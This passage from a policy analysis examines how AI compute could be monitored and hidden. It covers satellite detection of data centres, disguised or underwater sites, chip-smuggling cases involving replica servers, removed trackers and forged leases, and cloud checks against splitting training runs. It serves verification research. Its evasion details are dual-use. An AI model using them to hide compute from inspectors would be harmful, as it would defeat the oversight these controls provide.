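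Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. They acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis, which used an image classifier that Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test cannot show where detection begins to fail. It also does not show how well the classifier would work against an operator trying to hide.

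Small sites are also harder to pick out because there are far more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low, because it omits some company-owned and Chinese facilities. An inspectorate that makes ten visits a month would need about eleven years to visit 1,325 sites and 250 years to visit 30,000. A secret site may also not be on any list of data centres, in which case inspectors would have to search among other buildings. A test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag about one of 1,325 known data centres, but 1,000 of every million ordinary commercial buildings.

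In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses simulation to estimate that spreading a training run of 10²⁵ operations over small clusters would cost about three times as much as running it at one site. Rahman recommends requiring registration of clusters that exceed set thresholds for computing speed or memory.

### What an operator can change

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large sites can be found because their massive chillers are hard to hide. Publishing that observation doesn't change how much heat a site produces or the images a monitor already has, so it matters most for sites that operators have not yet designed.

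The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read satellite images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its own satellite-based model to companies. The lack of public detail gives a monitor little protection, since a well-funded operator could hire its own image analysts to learn what the images show.

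An operator trying to hide its computing capacity could change how heat leaves the building. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more computing into each rack, but an operator with a reason to hide might accept less dense racks and a larger building.

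Moving the site, for example to the seabed, can be far more expensive. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider an underwater training cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. They judge that infrared satellites would probably miss its heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but analysts would struggle to identify the source of the sound.

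The construction would be much easier to see. The operator would need pressure-resistant hulls and power cables. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the cables. Monitors can in principle track those ships by their transponders. Maintenance would be even harder. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and technicians often have to fix network faults by hand. The largest fully submerged capsule with a published power figure, from Microsoft's Project Natick, drew 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs.

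Teague and colleagues conclude that an operator is more likely to build underground or disguise a site on land as another kind of industry than to build underwater. An informed operator can choose the cheapest of these options, so the difficulty of building underwater is weak evidence of how well a monitor would do on land. Seismic sensors may pick up the machinery of an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby, so a monitor can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

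The easiest thing for an operator to disguise is the reason a site produces heat. The operator could declare the site an ordinary cloud facility or a cryptocurrency mine without hiding its cooling equipment. Changing a declared purpose, like changing the name on a cloud account, takes almost no effort, and a monitor has little means of checking the claim from outside. Epoch AI often does not know who uses a data centre, because AI companies keep many of their rental agreements secret.

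### India's nuclear tests of 1998

In December 1995, American satellites photographed India's secret preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Frank Wisner, the US ambassador, confronted Indian officials with the evidence, the story reached the press, and India did not go ahead. Indian engineers also learned from the episode which parts of their work were visible from orbit. They disguised and timed that work more carefully before the tests of 11 and 13 May 1998, which surprised the US government. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the intelligence failure for the CIA, also faulted American officials for assuming that India's new government would behave as their own would.

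In 1995 the United States prevented an Indian nuclear test by confronting India's government with satellite images, but this revealed part of its monitoring method. Each time a monitor of AI sites considered confronting a government with an image, it would face the same choice between using the evidence and keeping its method secret.

However, a data centre is harder to hide by timing activity around satellite passes. Workers at a test site can stop when a satellite is due, but a large data centre takes years to build and must be cooled day and night. Its operators could still disguise it, and analysts could still make the error of judgement that Jeremiah criticised. For example, an analyst who expects every AI site to have rows of fans may overlook one that has none.

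### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips and their supply chain to relying on detecting secret data centres, for four reasons. Distributed training will let many data centres act as one, so no single building need be large. Covert data centres may be hard to detect anyway. Chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity that an agreement would regulate. Few companies make chips, so a monitor has only a few places to watch. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

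A monitor can use satellite images now, without anyone's consent, and coarse images are free. Tracking chips from the factory, by contrast, requires the cooperation of manufacturers and governments, and checking where the chips end up may require inspectors inside data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore suggest using satellites as a first filter for facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, with other evidence to confirm the results.

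The two methods also limit each other's failures. If monitors could follow every new chip to a known site, only chips made before an agreement began could be hidden, so the search for buildings would be finite. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from production figures that about a million AI chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which sets a rough but high upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. They also conclude that monitors cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

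### How long a secret site might last

Wasil and colleagues define early detection as detection before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage in AI. To judge whether it would detect a site early enough, a monitor has to compare how long the site can stay hidden with how long the operator needs to benefit from it.

In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. The group also calculates that a covert project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

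A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for detection. At one kilowatt each, these would draw 1,500 megawatts, nearly one and a half times the capacity of the New Carlisle site in November 2026. An operator would need 150 buildings to keep each one at 10 megawatts, close to the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Newer chips would need less power, but the operator would probably still have to divide them among many buildings.

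The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough at less than 10 percent, according to a reader's comment on the group's blog. The reader objects that China might gain from the agreement even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. A small chance of success deters an operator only if it would lose something by being caught. The estimate is a forecasters' judgement about one scenario, and because it combines secrecy with speed, it doesn't show how long a project would be expected to stay hidden.

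The formula for random inspections also shows how much the length of exposure matters. If a monitor has the same chance d of discovering a hidden site every month, the chance that the site is still secret after t months is (1 − d)ᵗ. The table uses two invented values of d:

| Time exposed | Still secret if d = 1% | Still secret if d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a training run) | 97% | 86% |
| 27 months (construction and a training run) | 76% | 25% |
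| 10 years (a long covert project) | 30% | 0.2% |

Under these assumptions, even a weak search would probably detect a project that takes ten years, but a much better search would usually miss a short training run at an existing site. If falling computing requirements or better algorithms shortened the project, the monitor would lose much of the advantage it gets from a long search period.

This calculation is too favourable to the monitor in one respect, because analysts who miss a roof one month will probably miss it the next, as with disguised training on a chip. Other sources come closer to giving the monitor a new chance of detection each month, because every new employee is another possible whistleblower.

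## Chip sales records, shipment checks and smuggling cases

Most of the evidence on disguise so far comes from laboratories and simulations, where nobody had a large profit or a prison sentence at stake. Export controls are closer to a field trial. Since October 2022, sending the most advanced AI chips to China has required a US licence. Buyers elsewhere have to declare where the chips will go, and sellers and officials sometimes check. Buyers know about most of these checks because they fill in the forms and let the inspectors in.

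In the chip trade, the operators who know the monitoring methods are middlemen who declare one destination and ship to another. Most public evidence about them comes from indictments and news reports. Courts have not yet tested most of this evidence, so the accounts below of what defendants did are allegations.

### From the factory to the buyer

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and companies such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers. After that, as Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, describes, the hardware passes through a web of resellers. Each step leaves records, and different people are in a position to falsify them:

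| Step | Main records | Who could falsify them |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips and memory | Production counts, deliveries | The manufacturer, together with its customer |
| Sale by the chip designer | Invoices, chip serial numbers | The designer, together with the server maker |
| Server assembly and sale | Server serial numbers, the customer's stated end use | The customer, or staff at the server maker |
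| Distribution | Invoices, shipping papers, customs declarations | The distributor, the shipping company or the buyer |
| Installation | Certificate of use, data-centre lease, inspection report | The buyer, the landlord or a bribed inspector |
| Resale | Often only a private contract | The seller and the new owner |

The records are most reliable at the top of the supply chain, where few companies are involved and their books have to agree. TSMC dominates advanced chip production, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An Nvidia H200 uses six stacks of this memory. To hide the production of 10,000 H200s, TSMC and Nvidia would both have to falsify their books, and the memory makers' records would still show 60,000 more stacks than the recorded chips needed. An operator gains little from knowing that a monitor compares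 these numbers, because the operator controls none of them. The comparison is weaker where one government controls the chip factory, the memory factory and the customer.

Production records show how many chips exist but not where they end up. A reseller may sell its servers to a company set up to smuggle them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China. The shell company then disappears along with its records.

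Serial numbers can sometimes link the original sale of restricted hardware to the place it ended up. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, Dell sold 22 servers with restricted chips to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, and the servers ended up with a company in Shanghai. The reporters had documents submitted to Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with a person who knew about Dell's sale. Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore to defrauding suppliers.

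The serial numbers helped because somebody saw them in China and could compare them with the seller's records. They are much less useful in a warehouse the suspected smuggler controls, because serial number stickers are easy to copy.

### Dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with diverting servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived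 it.

Supermicro's compliance staff had noticed the growing orders. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that the staff put shipments on hold and began audits, and that the co-founder and the manager worked to get the holds lifted. The manager also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

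For a company audit in August 2025, the defendants and their associates allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. The real servers had already left for China. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, the broker and another man allegedly relabelled some of the replicas. Surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling, and prosecutors also cite the group's encrypted messages. The Justice Department's announcement does not say what first made investigators suspicious or whether the replicas deceived the inspectors.

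The inspectors had some warning that this could happen. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to others. Gregory Allen quoted the report in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The countermeasure was public eight months before the August audit, but inspectors still made visits to look at boxes and labels. Monitors need to follow news of such workarounds as carefully as operators do.

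Advance notice also helped the alleged smugglers, who needed time to set out the replicas. The calculations on random inspection assumed that operators learn of a visit only when inspectors arrive. If operators know earlier, they can prepare for each visit, so the chance of a visit no longer matters much. A surprise visit would have been harder to prepare for, but replicas left permanently on display could still pass it. To rule that out, inspectors would have to switch the servers on and check what they are, for instance with attestation.

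The cost of hiding was probably small compared with the gain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled servers may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On $510 million worth of servers, the mark-up would be $255 million to $510 million, shared among everyone involved. If the group had 3,000 replicas at $5,000 each (both figures are invented), the replicas would cost $15 million, or 3 to 6 percent of the mark-up. An inspection that replicas can defeat therefore adds very little to C in the hiding condition, and it deters smugglers only if they expect something else to expose them.

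### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers. According to the version The Citizen printed as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, the authorities used them only for shipments under investigation. One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

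The people the trackers were meant to catch already knew about them. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and another person had seen pictures of resellers removing them. The technique is also much older than AI chips, as a published court decision describes US customs officers putting a tracker in a crate of export-controlled equipment in 1985.

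Earlier in August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. An affidavit quotes a message telling one of them to look carefully for a tracker on a set of servers. The search for trackers did not prevent the charges, and the message became evidence that the group expected to be tracked. Reuters did not report whether a tracker played any part in the investigation.

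Trackers fit Kerckhoffs's distinction quite well, because the method can be public as long as the operator does not know which shipments carry a device and where it is. But the operator has the shipment in its hands and can search for this key. Suppose a monitor puts trackers into 5 percent of shipments at random, and a smuggler handles 50 shipments. Without a search, the chance that at least one tracker reaches China is

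1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰,

or about 92 percent. If the smuggler finds and removes nine out of ten trackers, only 0.5 percent of shipments carry one to China, and the chance falls to about 22 percent. That may still be enough to worry a smuggler who plans hundreds of shipments.

The authorities put trackers in shipments they already suspect. This makes each tracker more likely to be useful, but it also means that a smuggler who finds one learns that an investigation is under way and can stop, change routes or destroy records. Putting several trackers in one shipment only partly reduces this problem, because finding one is enough to warn the smuggler.

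### False documents and real payments

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announces charges that he smuggled servers worth more than $300 million, using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. He allegedly evaded the check on who would use the servers and where, which is a statement that the buyer supplies. He would therefore have known about this check from his first order.

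NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, where such purchases did not need a licence, and then to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. If each held eight chips, as is usual, they would contain about 8,500 H100s and draw roughly 10 megawatts. If they were all installed at one site, it would be near the limit of what satellites have been shown to find.

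The announcement does not explain how the case began, but the indictment relies partly on bank records. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies usually earn money by carrying goods and have no obvious reason to buy so many servers. A smuggler can list any end user on a form, but somebody has to pay for the servers, and the payment leaves a record at a bank the smuggler does not control.

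However, the financial evidence came late. The alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024, so the Chinese buyers probably had about two years' use of the chips before the arrest. A prosecution can punish the seller and reveal a smuggling route, but it doesn't recover the servers. Evidence that takes two years to emerge is of little use to a monitor trying to prevent a particular training run.

### Megaspeed

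The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is harder to interpret because nobody has established that the company broke the rules. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after identifying suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, and in November 2026 neither department disclosed any charges.

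According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*, *The New York Times* made the investigation public in October 2025. Megaspeed must have known about official suspicions since at least the June inspection.

The main evidence is a difference between two counts. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports, that Nvidia had not seen there.

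The missing GPUs could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not visited. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%* adds that Nvidia later claimed to have identified "substantially" all of the products. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026, the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist because of a significant risk of diversion, but presented no evidence that any had taken place.

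Even a complete count would depend on what the operator let inspectors see. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that staff who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian operations in 2025 had the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Head Topics, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits chips smuggled to China at Senate hearing*). Refusing to show a box doesn't prove anything, but it leaves a gap in the inspection. A public rule could close that gap, for instance by counting every unseen server as missing.

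How well shipment checks work also depends on who does them. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* notes that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept inspections. But Nvidia and Supermicro often leave the checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. A seller that finds a violation may lose a customer and face awkward questions about earlier sales, so a regulator or the parties to a treaty would want inspectors who gain nothing from a clean report.

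Counting the chips can show that they are all still in Malaysia, but not what Chinese customers may be doing with them over the internet. Finding that out requires checks on rented computing.

### Published warning signs

In May 2025, the Commerce Department published guidance to help companies recognise buyers who might divert AI chips. Its warning signs include a customer that bought no such chips before the 2022 controls, and a data centre that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space to run what it has ordered.

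Publishing the list is information sharing in Swire's terms, since both sellers and smugglers can read it. Smugglers can easily get around the signs that concern a company's history by buying an old company or borrowing a respectable name, but a lack of electricity is much harder to hide.

Epoch AI estimates that Company-1's $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. They would need nearly 100 megawatts at the Omaha calculation's 1.22 kilowatts per H100, and somewhat more if half were newer B200s, as Epoch AI assumes. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space such an order required. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

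Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson argued that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and "not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that startups use servers as assets to raise money for data-centre space. Many honest companies order chips before their buildings are ready, so a rule that blocked every such order would stop many legitimate purchases. A seller could avoid most of these mistakes by accepting the order and holding delivery until the site has power.

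Leases were allegedly forged to answer questions about capacity. It is unclear whether the published guidance prompted this, since the scheme began in 2024 and Supermicro's staff may have been asking about capacity anyway. The forgery falsified only the building's paperwork. A seller could have compared the lease with satellite images or asked the electricity company about the connection, which would have given it evidence that a forger cannot supply. This makes capacity the most durable of the published signs, provided somebody checks the site itself.

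Nobody has measured how much diversion the guidance prevented. In a second US case from March 2026, three people allegedly tried to get chips to China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the buyers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). This is Nvidia's account of its own checks, and it doesn't show how many similar buyers passed.

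The best evidence that stricter checks reduce smuggling comes from 2026. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, Nvidia drew up a list of approved Asian customers after its staff had visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users. More than half of its previous Asian customers were left off, though they could fix the problems and reapply. Industry sources said China then had a severe shortage of AI chips, and even low-end chips were selling out.

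The shortage may have had other causes. The Chinese government had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200, and Chinese factories could not make enough chips to meet demand. More than half of the customers dropped off the list, and many of them must have been honest unless most of Nvidia's Asian customers were smugglers. Still, the new checks improved on the old ones by replacing documents that buyers supplied with visits to buildings and conversations with users. Smugglers who knew this would have needed real data centres to pass.

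The US government has since widened the controls. Rules announced in November 2026 require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned companies that report their purchases, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In principle, this closes the route that Lui allegedly used, but smugglers can also see which countries the rules leave out. Nvidia announced further site checks after delivery and electronic tracking of chips at some foreign data centres.

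### How much smuggling goes undetected

Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling has changed substantially. In May 2025, CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that systems weighing nearly two tons were easy to track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion’* (2025). In October 2026, a spokesperson acknowledged "insignificant diversion". In December, Huang told the Senate he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but further down the chain than Nvidia's own customers.

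Outside estimates are much higher, and they have risen as more evidence has appeared. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, based its first estimate on a rough guess (CNAS 2023) and its second on a model that extrapolates from known cases (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that model to 2025, and Epoch AI then built its own model.

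| Estimate | Period | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, first estimate | 2023 | None given | Hundreds to low thousands of chips |
| CNAS, second estimate | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Whether the amount is "insignificant" depends partly on the comparison. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but roughly a third of China's. A company that sells chips worldwide may consider that small, but it is a large failure for a policy meant to limit computing in China.

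Epoch AI started from a list of allegations that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro indictment accounts for about 141,000 of these and the gap in Megaspeed's count for 111,000, together about nine tenths of the total. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing, which would reduce the total to 171,000.

The harder step is estimating the smuggling that nobody has reported. The known cases include only smugglers who were eventually caught, so Epoch AI had to assume what share of diverted computing comes to light. It chose a central value of about 25 percent, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. If known cases came to 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. More indictments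 alone would not resolve this uncertainty, because they could result from either more smuggling or better detection.

If any one smuggler's chance of being caught were also a quarter, and hiding cost almost nothing, the hiding condition would require a loss of more than four times the gain to deter smuggling. A long prison sentence may be that large a loss for a broker in California. But selling these chips is legal inside China, so a buyer there risks little more than its deposit.

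Exposed smuggling schemes also give a distorted picture of how chips are smuggled. Epoch AI notes that every known diversion went through middlemen, but middlemen advertise for customers, so journalists can find them. A company that arranges its own imports has no reason to advertise. Monitors who base their warning signs on past indictments will therefore learn most about the kinds of smuggling they already catch. Known cases can still show that smugglers can beat a particular check. If servers reached China while their replicas stood in a warehouse, a visual inspection is not enough, however rare such schemes may be.

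Evidence from inside China partly avoids the problem, because it does not depend on US investigators catching anyone. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles to get a second estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the volume per seller could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

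Comparing two countries' customs records is another way to look for smuggled servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, so smuggling would be expected to leave a gap like this one, of $3.2 billion. But countries also record goods in transit differently, and not every server contains restricted chips, so Epoch AI claims only that the figures are consistent with smuggling. The comparison works for now because a smuggler would have to falsify records in both countries to defeat it, but it would stop working if China stopped publishing its figures.

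## Customer checks at cloud providers

An operator that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how renting became common as the United States tightened its export controls. US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but renting the same chips in other countries seemed to be legal. Companies built data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to sell computing to Chinese customers, and those countries rose into the top ten importers.

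A cloud provider is better able than a shipment inspector to notice this arrangement, because it controls the chips and decides who may use them.

### What a provider knows about a customer

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers already record. Providers keep each customer's name, billing address, card details, IP addresses and times of access. They also know how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long, since they need this information to set the chips aside. To look after their equipment, they measure energy use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not collect the customer's code or training data, because doing so would violate the customer's privacy.

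Some of this information is only as good as the customer's word, while the provider measures the rest itself:

| Information | Where the provider gets it | What a customer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, owners, purpose of the work | The customer's statements and documents | Give a different answer or use a front company |
| Payment | Card or bank records | Have another company pay |
| Location of the users | Internet addresses | Connect through another country |
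| Number of chips and hours | The provider's own records | Rent less, wait longer or split the order |
| Energy use and traffic | The provider's equipment | Change how the work runs, usually at a loss of speed |

Publishing a check undermines customers' statements more than the provider's measurements, because a customer can open an account in another company's name but still has to reserve 10,000 chips from someone to train on them. However, the measurements do not show who is behind an account, so a provider still needs the statements to enforce a rule about particular companies or countries.

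### The rules in December 2026

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Providers would also have to report any foreign transaction that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Another firm, Baker Botts, says they would have to certify their checks every year and be responsible for their foreign resellers. The proposal was not binding. Reporting training would be harder than verifying identity, because the provider would have to work out what a customer's chips are doing rather than ask for a passport.

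Congress has meanwhile considered whether export law should cover rented computing. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of controlled hardware over a network if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by early December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach new chip controls to the annual defence bill, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. One draft in circulation would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

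The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A data centre that starts providing such a service later needs a licence itself. Data centres that already provide one have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

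Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats this number from TechCrunch. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Even at full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a frontier training run. They would draw less than a megawatt, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably.

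The same rule introduced the new licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

Enforcement depends heavily on customer checks. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters to get and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The exporter therefore relies on the data centre's account of what a customer said about its owners, and a customer's false answer is repeated in every later record.

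The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. This gives customers a reason to lie about their work, since the same chips can train a recommender or a language model. A data centre that grants the exemption on a customer's word has no check against false claims.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The Bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. It now maintains that the existing rules have prohibited renting such capacity to Chinese companies since 2023. Nvidia is implementing the rule and supports a law that would explicitly authorise it, according to CBS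 News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Until Congress or a court settles the question, a foreign data centre with valuable Chinese customers has an argument for withholding information about them.

### Splitting a run to stay under a threshold

When a reporting threshold is public, customers know how much compute they can rent without triggering a report. Compute structuring means splitting or altering a job so that no part of it appears to meet the threshold. Seferis and Fist describe three ways to do this. A customer can run the pieces one after another and pass the partly trained weights along, run them at the same time on several accounts, or disguise training as other work.

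They argue that providers can detect all three using records they mostly have already. Their method first measures each job's total operations, its speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds the thresholds for all three measures, and as potentially training if it exceeds only one or two. The method also accepts a customer's declaration that a job is training, which is safe because a customer with something to hide would not volunteer it.

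The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, because small pieces can add up to a large run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations where the law sets 10²⁶. About 116 H100s running at full speed would reach 10²⁴ in 100 days.

The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the combined operations reach the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years. Performing 10²⁶ operations in that time would take roughly 800 to 1,060 H100s, close to the Commerce Department's figure of 750.

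The speed limit makes it hard to avoid detection by splitting a run over time. Suppose an operator divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into twenty consecutive five-day jobs, each under a different account. Each job is only a twentieth of the legal threshold. But to finish in five days, each job needs about 11,600 H100s at full speed, which is at least ten times the speed limit. The method therefore flags every job, even if the provider never connects the accounts.

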